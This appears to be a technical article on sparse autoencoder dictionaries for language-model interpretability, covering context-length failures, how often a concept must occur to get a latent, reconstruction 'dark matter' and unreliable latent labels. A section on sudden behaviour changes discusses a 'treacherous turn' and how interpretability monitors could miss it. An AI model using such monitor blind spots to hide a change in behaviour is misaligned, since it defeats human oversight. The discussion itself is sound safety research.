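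Both tests went to eight times the training length, so that ratio cannot explain why GPT-2's dictionaries collapsed and Llama's did not. A more likely reason is that GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token, so tokens beyond the training length carry vectors that were absent from the dictionaries' training data. Llama instead encodes position inside the attention calculation, by rotating the query and key vectors.

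Training length may also matter, because activations change most near the start of a text. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) measured reconstruction error by position for dictionaries on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero at the first token and rose quickly over the next few. For the output of the attention heads, it was nearly flat after 100 tokens. For the residual stream, it kept rising and levelled off more gradually. The residual stream is the running total that each layer adds to, and most dictionaries are trained on it. Training on stretches of 1,024 tokens therefore covers more of the range in which activations are still changing than training on stretches of 128.

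*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of what dictionaries fail to reconstruct, discarded the first 200 tokens of every 1,024-token stretch because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which trained a dictionary on 1,024-token stretches, reports that quality varied by less than 5 percent between positions 10 and 1,000. All those positions lie within the training length, so the result does not show whether quality holds in longer text.

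The documents in the Llama test differed from the training data in type as well as length, so position may not explain all of the 12 percent.

### The lengths in use

Gao and colleagues, who used the shortest stretches of any major project, listed this as a limitation. They thought 64 tokens might be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours to appear. Most later projects have used longer stretches, but several have not reported the length. Lieberum and colleagues did not give it in their account of training the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Neither did McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in *Gemma Scope 2*. They used largely the same method for the Gemma 3 models, then continued training on chatbot conversations. The Qwen Team also left the length out of its description of training in *Qwen-Scope*, the largest open release of 2026. Two smaller releases do include it: *REINS SAE*, a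 set of dictionaries for steering experiments, and *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, which compares that model with a version fine-tuned to imitate a personality.

| Release | Model | Training context length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | 64 |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 (also tested at 8,192) |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Not stated (quality measured at 1,024) |
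| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Not stated (quality measured at 1,024) |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Not stated |
| *REINS SAE* | Several | 1,024 |
| *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* | Qwen 3.5 9B | 512 |

A few dictionaries are trained on stretches of text as long as their model's context window. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the research group EleutherAI did this for two small Pythia models, using stretches of 2,049 tokens. That is feasible because the models' context windows are short. Llama 3.1 has a context window of 131,072 tokens, which is 128 times the training length in Llama Scope and 16 times the length of Llama Scope's long-context test.

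Newer methods extend the range further. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) reports tests at up to two million tokens on RULER, a set of tasks that require a model to find and combine information scattered through a long text. The method's average score was 60.5 at one million tokens and 49.3 at two million, but at one million it scored 95.0 on a task that involves following a value as it passes from one variable name to another. A model that can follow a value this way must have some internal record of text from much further back than any dictionary in the table covers.

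The standard quality checks would not reveal a problem at late positions. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing dictionaries, uses 128-token contexts for its core measures of sparsity and of how well the model still predicts text. Neuronpedia's page for one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists the same length for the automatic scoring of labels. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries could do well on checks like these because their failure began at token 129.

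### What changes as the model reads more

Longer text could matter even where reconstruction stays accurate, because how a model interprets a sentence depends on what came before it. Anthropic reported preliminary evidence of this in September 2025. Its researchers had earlier found that a text and its translation activate many of the same latents, measuring the overlap as the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on either. When they revisited these results, they noticed that the overlap between English and French versions grew with the length of the sample.

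They considered two explanations. Longer samples might contain more activity unrelated to meaning, such as activity from latents that respond to position in the text or fire because the dictionary is imperfect. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it reads, and this representation might be largely the same in both languages.

To decide between them, the researchers took paired English and French paragraphs and compared only their first sentences, then only their last. The last sentences usually overlapped more, although they are no longer than first sentences on average. When the researchers repeated the comparison with unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first.

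The second comparison matters most for judging dictionaries. The overlap between unrelated texts shrank at later positions, but it should have grown as well if the dictionary had begun firing indiscriminately there, as Bloom's did on GPT-2. This favours the idea that the model represented each text more specifically by the end. The effect appeared within single paragraphs, so it is not evidence about what happens after thousands of tokens. But it does mean that the same sentence can activate different latents depending on how much text comes before it, and a dictionary trained on 64-token stretches learns mostly from the early, less specific representations.

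### Good reconstruction with a latent missing

Bloom's dictionaries reconstructed late tokens badly. A dictionary that reconstructs late tokens well can still lack a latent for a feature that appears only in long contexts. These two failures need different tests and remedies.

Researchers can easily detect bad reconstruction by plotting the error against position, as Anders and Bloom did, without knowing what any latent means. The remedy is probably to train on longer text. Anders and Bloom hoped that longer training stretches would solve the problem, and the Llama Scope team expected that a little further training on long text would improve its dictionaries, but neither had tried it.

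A missing latent for a rare feature hardly affects the average error. Suppose a feature is active on one in every 1,000 late tokens, and having no latent for it doubles the error on those tokens. The average error then rises by 0.1 percent, far too little to notice beside the 12 percent in Llama Scope. The test also covered only 166 documents, about 1.3 million tokens in total, so a feature that appears in one long document in 1,000 had an 85 percent chance of being absent.

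Reconstruction quality is usually measured by the share of variance the dictionary explains, which can hide large gaps. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few entries of the activation take enormous values. In some of these models, a single direction accounts for up to 99.9 percent of the variance, so a dictionary that reproduces this direction scores very well whatever else it misses. Their dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

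In Llama 3.1 8B, the enormous values occur mainly at the first token, so leaving that token out lowers the direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share stays at 99.7 percent even without the first token. For some models, a high score on late tokens is therefore weak evidence even when researchers exclude the start of the text.

A dictionary trained on short text may still have latents for long-range information. The model may use the same direction whether the relevant passage is ten tokens back or 10,000, in which case a latent learned from short text will also work on long text. This may be part of why Llama Scope's dictionaries held up on longer text.

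Testing whether a dictionary lacks a latent for long-context information requires choosing a particular concept. Researchers could take a long document, change an early passage that affects the meaning of a much later sentence, and record the activations at that sentence for both versions. Comparing a classifier on the full activations with the best single latent, as in the earlier test on labelled texts, would show whether the latent is missing. Longer training stretches would help only if they contained enough examples of the feature. Some researchers have instead redesigned the dictionary to use token order or to work on averages over whole passages.

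### Whether a sudden change of behaviour would be visible

The GPT-2 result also started an argument about safety, in which one participant took it as further evidence that dictionaries work poorly on inputs even slightly unlike their training data. That would make dictionaries a doubtful tool for detecting a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. The participant thought dictionaries might still be useful for other purposes, such as steering a model or flagging anomalies.

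Another participant objected that unusual behaviour need not involve unusual activations. A model that pursues the wrong goal in a new environment may be combining concepts it has used many times before. A dictionary trained on ordinary text could then have latents for all of those concepts.

Some later evidence favours the first view, at least for unusual inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding (2026)* reports that prompts unlike a model's training data activate more latents than familiar ones and often have a larger reconstruction error, so a dictionary's poor performance could be a useful warning sign. However, Bloom's dictionaries showed both increases on ordinary web pages past 128 tokens. A monitor based on these measures could therefore flag every long conversation unless it compared each token with others at a similar position.

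The finding also concerns unusual prompts, not the unusual behaviour that the objection was about. A model could start behaving differently in the middle of a routine task, on text that looks like everything before it. If it did so using familiar features, the dictionary would reconstruct the activations normally, and a monitor would have to recognise the change from which latents were active. If the change depended on a feature that forms only after thousands of tokens, the dictionary might have no latent for it, and the extra reconstruction error on a few tokens would be easy to overlook.

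## How often a concept must occur before a dictionary learns it

A missing rare concept barely changes the average reconstruction error, so a better test of coverage is to list concepts within the model's knowledge and look for a latent for each. Researchers did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and found that a concept's chance of having its own latent depends mainly on how often the concept occurs in text and how many working latents the dictionary has.

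### The missing London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt ending with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described what each one responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the latent's main subject. The standard was fairly strict. A latent described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but one described with "especially" instead of "such as" only just did.

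The model could list all the London boroughs when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them. But even in the dictionary of 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

The true share could be higher. A latent would count as missing if it ranked sixth on the final token or had a vague description. Descriptions of rarely firing latents may be vaguer because there are fewer examples to write them from.

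The researchers tested which concepts get latents using chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single-word names that have few other common meanings and vary widely in frequency. They estimated each frequency by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for the name with a space on either side. This method overcounts words like "lead", which is both a metal and a verb, and it misses names followed by a comma or full stop, so the frequencies are approximate.

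Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or not at all did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts in all four categories. The frequency a concept needed to get a latent was similar across categories, so an animal and a vegetable that are equally common have about the same chance of having one.

### One over the number of live latents

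For each dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found the frequency at which a concept becomes more likely than not to have its own latent. It was consistently slightly below one over the number of live latents:

threshold frequency ≈ 1 / (number of live latents)

The smallest dictionary had about a million live latents, so its threshold was near one occurrence in a million tokens. The largest had about 12 million, so its threshold was near one in 12 million. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. They list this link between frequency and dictionary size among their key results.

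The chance that a concept has a latent rises gradually, along an S-shaped curve, with the logarithm of its frequency, so some concepts above the threshold have no latent and some below it do.

The count of live latents is also slightly uncertain, because some working latents for concepts near the threshold may count as dead.

The researchers speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, a common pattern where the *n*th most frequent item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the first. If a dictionary assigns its latents to concepts roughly in order of frequency, one with *N* live latents reaches about the *N*th most frequent concept, whose frequency is proportional to 1/*N*.

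The results do not show whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAE's training text or in the model's. The SAE's training text was very similar to the text used to pretrain Claude 3 Sonnet, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The SAE's training text may have contained too few examples of a rare concept, or the model may represent the concept less distinctly because it was rare in pretraining. Adding rare material to the SAE's training text could help in the first case but probably not in the second.

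All three dictionaries came from one layer of one model. If the rule holds elsewhere, it gives a quick estimate for other dictionaries. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary had 16 million latents, about 15 million of them live, so its threshold would be about one in 15 million tokens. The largest Qwen dictionaries released in 2026 have roughly 128,000 latents, so their threshold would be about one in 128,000 tokens even if none are dead. Most concepts rarer than that would probably have no latent of their own in these dictionaries.

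### The cost of reaching rarer concepts

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens calls for a dictionary with about a billion live latents. That is roughly 83 times as many as the 12 million in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The SAE also needs examples. If it has to see a feature some fixed number of times before learning it, the amount of training text must grow 83-fold as well. The cost of training is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it grows by a factor of

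83 × 83 ≈ 7,000

This assumes that the share of dead latents stays the same. That share grew with dictionary size in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, and if it kept growing, a billion live latents would require an even larger dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues also found that, as the compute budget grew, they got the lowest loss by increasing the number of latents somewhat faster than the number of training steps. Scaling this way would make the increase smaller than 7,000-fold. But rare concepts barely affect the loss, so training chosen to minimise it may include too few examples of them.

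The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model. With their methods, extracting the features of all layers would take much more computation than training the model itself. They suggested two ways to reduce this computation. A mixture of experts, which runs only part of a network on each input, could let a very large dictionary run with little computation. Gradient information from the language model could let the SAE learn rare features from less text.

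### Olah's "dark matter"

Two months later Chris Olah, one of the study's co-authors, asked in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* how many features such dictionaries might miss. The dictionaries had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which of its streets intersect. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each has a feature, the model has at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary had found, and the additional features are correspondingly rarer in text.

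The same reasoning applies to people. The model could identify Olah, although no dictionary was close to having a latent for him. The model may also have features that help it reproduce particular memorised passages, and these could be extremely numerous and extremely rare.

Olah compared these features to dark matter in the original sense of matter that astronomers cannot see but whose influence they can observe. Dictionary learning is like a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves. Rare features could be the great majority of all features, though each matters less because it is seldom active. Below some frequency, finding individual features may be impossible in practice, and researchers would have to study them indirectly.

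That limit may not be permanent if some variant of dictionary learning can be made orders of magnitude more efficient. Olah saw this as a critical open question and considered it possible but very uncertain. By the calculation above, increasing the number of live latents from 12 million to 1.2 billion would take 10,000 times the computation with the existing method.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring features from knowledge. The model clearly stores facts about individual coffee shops, but that doesn't imply it has a separate direction for each shop.

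### Why common features take the latents

Training lowers the average loss over tokens, so the benefit of a latent depends on how often it is useful. Suppose a feature is active on a share *p* of tokens, always with strength 1. Without a latent for it, the squared reconstruction error is higher by 1 on those tokens, which adds *p* to the average. If the feature occurs on one token in a million, a new latent can reduce the average error by at most 0.000001, before counting the sparsity penalty.

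Now consider a common feature, active on one token in 1,000, that has two variants. It could be a feature for San Francisco that points in a slightly different direction when the text is about tourism than when it is about technology companies. Suppose the two directions are about 11 degrees apart and the variants are equally common. A single latent halfway between them is about 6 degrees from each, which leaves a squared error of roughly 0.01 whenever it fires. Replacing it with two latents removes that error and saves

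0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The split improves the reconstruction by 1 percent on the tokens where San Francisco comes up, but it lowers the average loss ten times as much as learning the rare feature would. With these numbers, the rare feature would have to occur on more than one token in 100,000 for learning it to lower the average loss more than the split does.

Splits of this kind are common in practice. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also learn features that aren't splits of common ones. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

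An SAE can give common features a disproportionate share of its latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated artificial data from 800 features in ten groups of 80, with some groups much more common than others, and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents that went to a group was approximately proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common as another received about 25 times as many latents. When group frequencies follow Zipf's law, this formula gives about 38 of the 80 latents to the most common group and one or two to the rarest.

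Rarity also slows learning after a latent has been assigned to the right feature. Let *u* be the feature's direction and *d* the latent's current one. On tokens where the feature is active, the gradient of the squared error is 2(d − u). It is zero on all other tokens, so the average is

2p(d − u)

Each step of ordinary gradient descent shrinks the gap between *d* and *u* by a fraction proportional to *p*. At the same learning rate, a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens takes 10,000 times as long to learn as one that occurs once in 1,000.

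Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales up the updates of weights whose gradients are usually small. This helps only partly. In a simplified analysis, *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slowest direction still takes longer to learn than the fastest, by a factor of at least the square root of the ratio of firing rates. In the example, that factor would be at least 100.

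Slow learning and uneven allocation need different remedies. Longer training gives the dictionary more time to learn rare features, but it doesn't help if using a latent to split a common feature still lowers the loss more than using it for a rare one.

### Dividing out the firing rate

Vafaii and colleagues (October 2026) correct the slow learning with a natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes a probabilistic model's predictions, rather than by how much it changes the weights, as ordinary gradient descent does. Turning the direction of a latent that almost never fires has little effect on those predictions overall, so the natural gradient allows a larger turn.

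The BeFOND method has no encoder. Each latent is either on or off. To estimate which are on, the method starts with a prior probability for each latent and revises it over several rounds. In each round, latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the same part of the activation. The method then updates the decoder.

Let Φ be the decoder matrix and Φ* the best decoder for the current batch, given the estimates of which latents are on. Let E be a matrix that records how often each pair of latents is on together, with the firing rate of each latent on its diagonal. The theorem compares how the two kinds of gradient change Φ over time:

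ordinary gradient: dΦ/dt = −η(Φ − Φ*)E

natural gradient: dΦ/dt = −η(Φ − Φ*)

Here η sets the learning speed. With the ordinary gradient, the matrix E slows learning in every direction that involves rarely active latents. The ratio of the slowest direction's learning time to the fastest's is at least the ratio of the highest firing rate to the lowest. The natural gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a similar matrix based on the prior probabilities. If that matrix equals E, its inverse cancels E and every direction improves at the same rate.

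The theorem also assumes that the estimates of which latents are on stay fixed during the update. In real training, the two matrices will rarely match exactly. Vafaii and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for that case, where the speed depends on how closely the matrices match.

They tested the method on SynthSAEBench, which generates activations from known features. They used 16,384 features and gave each SAE the same number of latents, enough to represent every feature. Their main measure for rare features was the F1 score on the rarest quarter, which is 1 if the matched latents fire exactly when the features are present.

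Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND with several existing designs, including three widely used ones. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents over a whole batch, JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries. They first ran these designs with standard settings, then with a falling learning rate, retuned sparsity and remedies for dead latents.

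| Method | F1 on rarest quarter, standard settings | Dead latents, standard settings | F1 on rarest quarter, modified settings | Dead latents, modified settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 1,672 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 8,092 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 5,159 | 0.846 | 495 |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | fewer than 1 on average | – | – |

BeFOND scored highest in both comparisons, but the modified settings closed most of the gap for JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Much of the poor performance on rare features therefore came from wasted latents and badly chosen settings. But keeping latents alive is not enough. Matching pursuit, an older method that picks latents one at a time, had about two dead latents and still scored only 0.824.

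Vafaii and colleagues combined their inference method with ordinary gradients to isolate the effect of the learning rule. After 100,000 updates, this version had not reached a score of 0.280 on rare features, which full BeFOND reached after 1,000 updates. This is good evidence that the rule speeds up learning, but they tuned each version separately, so the rule was not the only difference.

The benchmark has no very rare features, and this test also has a latent available for every feature, so features don't have to compete for them. The Claude 3 Sonnet threshold depends on the number of live latents, which suggests that this competition, which the theorem does not address, is a large part of the problem there.

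Dividing by the firing rate cannot supply missing examples either. BeFOND used batches of 2,048 examples on the benchmark. At that size, a feature that occurs on one token in 10 million appears in only about one batch in 4,900. Dividing by the firing rate can make better use of that batch, but the others contain no information about the feature.

Results on real activations are encouraging for common concepts. Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 524,000 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and tested how well the single best latent could solve each of 113 classification tasks. After about 6 million training tokens, BeFOND matched a Gemma Scope dictionary of the same size trained on 8 billion. After 50 million tokens, its average accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for the Gemma Scope dictionary.

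This reduction in data could make larger dictionaries practical to train, but a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably not appear in a sample of 50 million, and these tasks would not show that it was missing. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to process the same amount of training data.

### Rare latents differ between training runs

If a dictionary has too few latents for all the rare features, chance should influence which ones it learns. Song and colleagues tested how far dictionaries agree by training SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model. The runs used the same 500 million tokens and settings but started from different random weights. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in another to maximize the overall similarity of their directions. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are identical.

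| Firing rate per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity of matched directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The similarity of the directions also predicts whether the latents mean the same thing. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in a pair and rate how alike the descriptions were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58 had an average rating of 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

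Scores for the 127 rarest latents varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so many must have had fairly close partners while others had none. A low score may mean that the two runs learned different real features, that one run learned a feature imperfectly, or that the latent is an artefact. Lack of data was probably not the only cause, since even a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would have had about 50 examples in the training text.

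These results support the competition account. Using artificial data with known features, Song and colleagues found that an SAE with too few latents recovered the common groups better than the rare ones. Training several dictionaries and combining their latents could therefore uncover more rare features, but it would also collect artefacts. Checking whether a latent appears in several runs is a less reliable way to filter these out when the latent is rare.

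### Rare concepts made of common features

A concept may have no latent because the model does not give it a separate feature, a possibility that Templeton and colleagues raise. For example, if a dictionary has one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, the two together could identify New York City. The dictionary would then capture the information without a separate latent for the city.

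Combining features is an efficient way to represent many rare things. A thousand features taken three at a time give about 166 million combinations, which would be more than enough to represent every coffee shop in San Francisco. If the model represents rare things this way, Olah's estimate greatly overstates the number of undiscovered features. The borough test would have the same problem, because it counted concepts without establishing that each has its own feature.

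A new latent in a larger dictionary may not correspond to a separate feature in the model. Suppose the model represents a concept with two features at right angles, each with strength 1. A dictionary with a latent for each feature has a sparsity penalty proportional to 2. A single latent that points between them reconstructs the same activation with strength 1.41, so its penalty is about 30 percent lower. If the two features occur together often enough, training may create a latent for the combination even though the model has no separate feature for it.

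Some direct evidence suggests that groups of latents capture concepts better than single ones. In July 2024, Anthropic compared latents with text on their supposed topics and found signs that several latents jointly represent a broad topic. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues tested this systematically on two image models, using pictures that people had labelled with attributes such as a striped belly. For each attribute, they selected one latent, then kept adding the latent that best covered the remaining examples until the match stopped improving. The groups consistently matched the labels better than the best single latents did.

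This result only partly supports the New York example. Klotz and colleagues counted an attribute as present if any latent in the group fired. Their groups could therefore work well when several narrow latents each cover some of the examples, as when a dictionary has split one concept. Identifying New York City instead requires both latents to fire together. Even then, they may not distinguish it from Buffalo, which is also a large city in New York State that is not a capital.

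Enlarging the dictionary did not solve the problem in these image models. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents tended to respond less reliably when Klotz and colleagues changed a single attribute of an image. They found that moderate sizes gave the best balance.

For language models, researchers could train a second classifier on the dictionary's reconstructions and add it to the earlier comparison between a classifier on the full activations and the best single latent. If both classifiers work but no single latent does, a combination of latents carries the information. If only the classifier on the full activations works, the dictionary has failed to capture the information, leaving it in the reconstruction error.

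The combination objection therefore weakens the claim that dictionaries lose rare information, but it does little to help someone find unknown concepts. Twelve million live latents form about 72 trillion possible pairs, far too many to inspect. The labels of the individual latents would mention cities and New York State, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the combination has a special role.

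### What larger dictionaries still fail to reconstruct

Information that is not in the latents, alone or in combination, must be in the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines this error, which it calls "dark matter", on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The term covers all of the error, whether or not it comes from rare features.

The researchers fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

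x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They call the part that Bx predicts the linear error, and the remainder the nonlinear error. The split is useful because features without a latent should mostly show up in the linear part. If such a feature has direction *u*, we can estimate its missing contribution in two linear steps, by projecting the activation onto *u* to get the feature's approximate strength and then multiplying that strength by *u*.

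About half of the error was linear, ranging from 15 to 72 percent across dictionaries. The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if new latents were covering missing features. When the number of active latents per token was held fixed, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell slightly in other layers.

This helps explain a second finding, that larger dictionaries do badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The smaller dictionary's squared error on a token, multiplied by a constant, predicts the larger one's well. Adding latents does little for a token with a large nonlinear error. Rare features may also contribute. By the Claude 3 Sonnet rule, a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens is far below the threshold for dictionaries of both 16,000 and 131,000 latents, so both will usually fail to capture it where it appears.

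Two further experiments suggest that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. The researchers trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part may still contain some features. A better method for choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

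It is unclear what the nonlinear error consists of. It may include nonlinear functions of features, which a standard SAE could never learn. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* also proposes, in its journal abstract, that the SAE itself introduces some error. In either case, researchers cannot use total unexplained variance to estimate how many features a dictionary lacks.

The linear part also cannot serve as a measure of very rare features, because the analysis used about 247,000 activations from 300 stretches of text. A sample of that size would probably not include any given feature that occurs once in a million tokens.

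## Labels written from the strongest examples

Even if a dictionary has a working latent for a rare concept, researchers may overlook it because the label describes only the latent's top-activating examples. Researchers ran into this problem before they applied sparse autoencoders to language models.

### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. They ran the model on about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages chosen for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly.

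In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of particular songs. In the question-answering passages, they described events and began with an exact date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who used only one collection would have had a plausible label and no reason to doubt it.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' top sets but only 14 percent of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The top sentences for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that the model uses a direction to represent a concept.

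Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error, but mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so those furthest along any direction tend to share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so the topic changes with the collection. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several collections.

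SAE latents are much sparser than BERT neurons, so these percentages may not apply to them. But a good label score is weak evidence for SAE latents too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for trained dictionaries.

### How a language model writes and grades a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used labelling procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model in stretches of 256 tokens. For each latent, they then showed another language model 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200.

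The text Paulo and colleagues sampled affected which latents they could label. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent never fired on the first sample. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5 percent never fired. When they switched to the Pile, which is closer to the training data, this fell to 1 percent, even with 256-token stretches. Many of the latents that had not fired were therefore working, but the first sample lacked the text needed to activate them.

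Researchers usually grade a label by simulation, in which a language model uses the label to predict the latent's activations. Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that take less compute. In detection, the model decides whether a whole text activates the latent. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

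In one comparison, labels written only from the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out texts that did not activate the latent, but they often failed to match texts that activated it weakly. Labels written from the whole range of activations matched more of these texts, but some were too broad to be useful. Grading labels only on the strongest examples would hide the failures on weakly activating texts.

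The texts that do not activate the latent are just as important. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a label that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score.

Suppose one text in 1,000 contains "stop", and a tenth of those activate the latent. A test with 100 random inactive texts has only about a 9 percent chance of including one that contains the word. The label "stop" will therefore usually get a perfect score, even though nine out of ten passages that match it in ordinary text do not activate the latent.

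A latent with a rare trigger, such as one unusual command in a server log, could be labelled "computer logs", and almost any set of random texts would confirm the label. Someone searching the labels for that command would not find the latent.

The solution is to include inactive texts that resemble the active ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) selected such texts by similarity and found that they better exposed wrong labels, which tended to be too broad. Delisle and Tan test each label on up to 50 random inactive texts and up to 50 harder ones, on which a latent with a similar decoder direction fires. They use one language model to write the labels and another to test them, but the labels are based on only about 500,000 tokens. If tokens were independent, a latent that fires on one token in a million would have a 61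 percent chance of never firing in that sample.

Another check is to write new text from the label and see whether the latent fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples where it did not. One latent had a label about web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate it at all. Another was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

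### Specificity and sensitivity

A latent can fail to match its label in two ways. Anthropic distinguishes them with two probabilities:

specificity = P(concept is present | latent fires)

sensitivity = P(latent fires | concept is present)

The latent fired on every top-activating example, so these examples provide evidence only about specificity, which statisticians usually call precision. To measure sensitivity, researchers need texts that contain the concept, whether or not the latent fires on them.

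In July 2024, Anthropic tried to collect such texts for four latents that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens on a scale from 0 to 10. These snippets, about 20 million tokens per concept, did not contain enough relevant text to study the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Rarer concepts require more ratings. If one snippet in 100,000 mentions a concept, collecting 100 relevant snippets takes about 10 million ratings.

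The latents for the other three concepts (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions) did not fire on most of the relevant snippets. For example, Claude gave a 10 to a passage about molecules that keep nerve fibres from growing through scars, but the brain sciences latent did not fire anywhere in it. Lack of context was probably not the reason, because the model processed each snippet within a stretch of 2,048 tokens.

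Some other latents were more sensitive, though often less specific. The one that fired on the most brain science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, which were not always about brains. A latent for the history of tourist attractions fired on every tourist attraction snippet rated 9 or higher.

These results could mean that a latent responds unreliably to its concept, or that it responds reliably to something narrower than its label suggests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by not using labels. They collected 15 activating examples for each latent from a sample of 2 million tokens, keeping ten tokens on either side of the activating one. They then had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts for each latent and measured its sensitivity as the share of those texts that activated it.

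Tian and colleagues tested latents from a dictionary of about one million for Gemma 2 2B, and most scored well. However, of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were badly written, the researchers asked people to compare them with the original examples. The raters judged 79 percent of the new texts that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of real activating texts.

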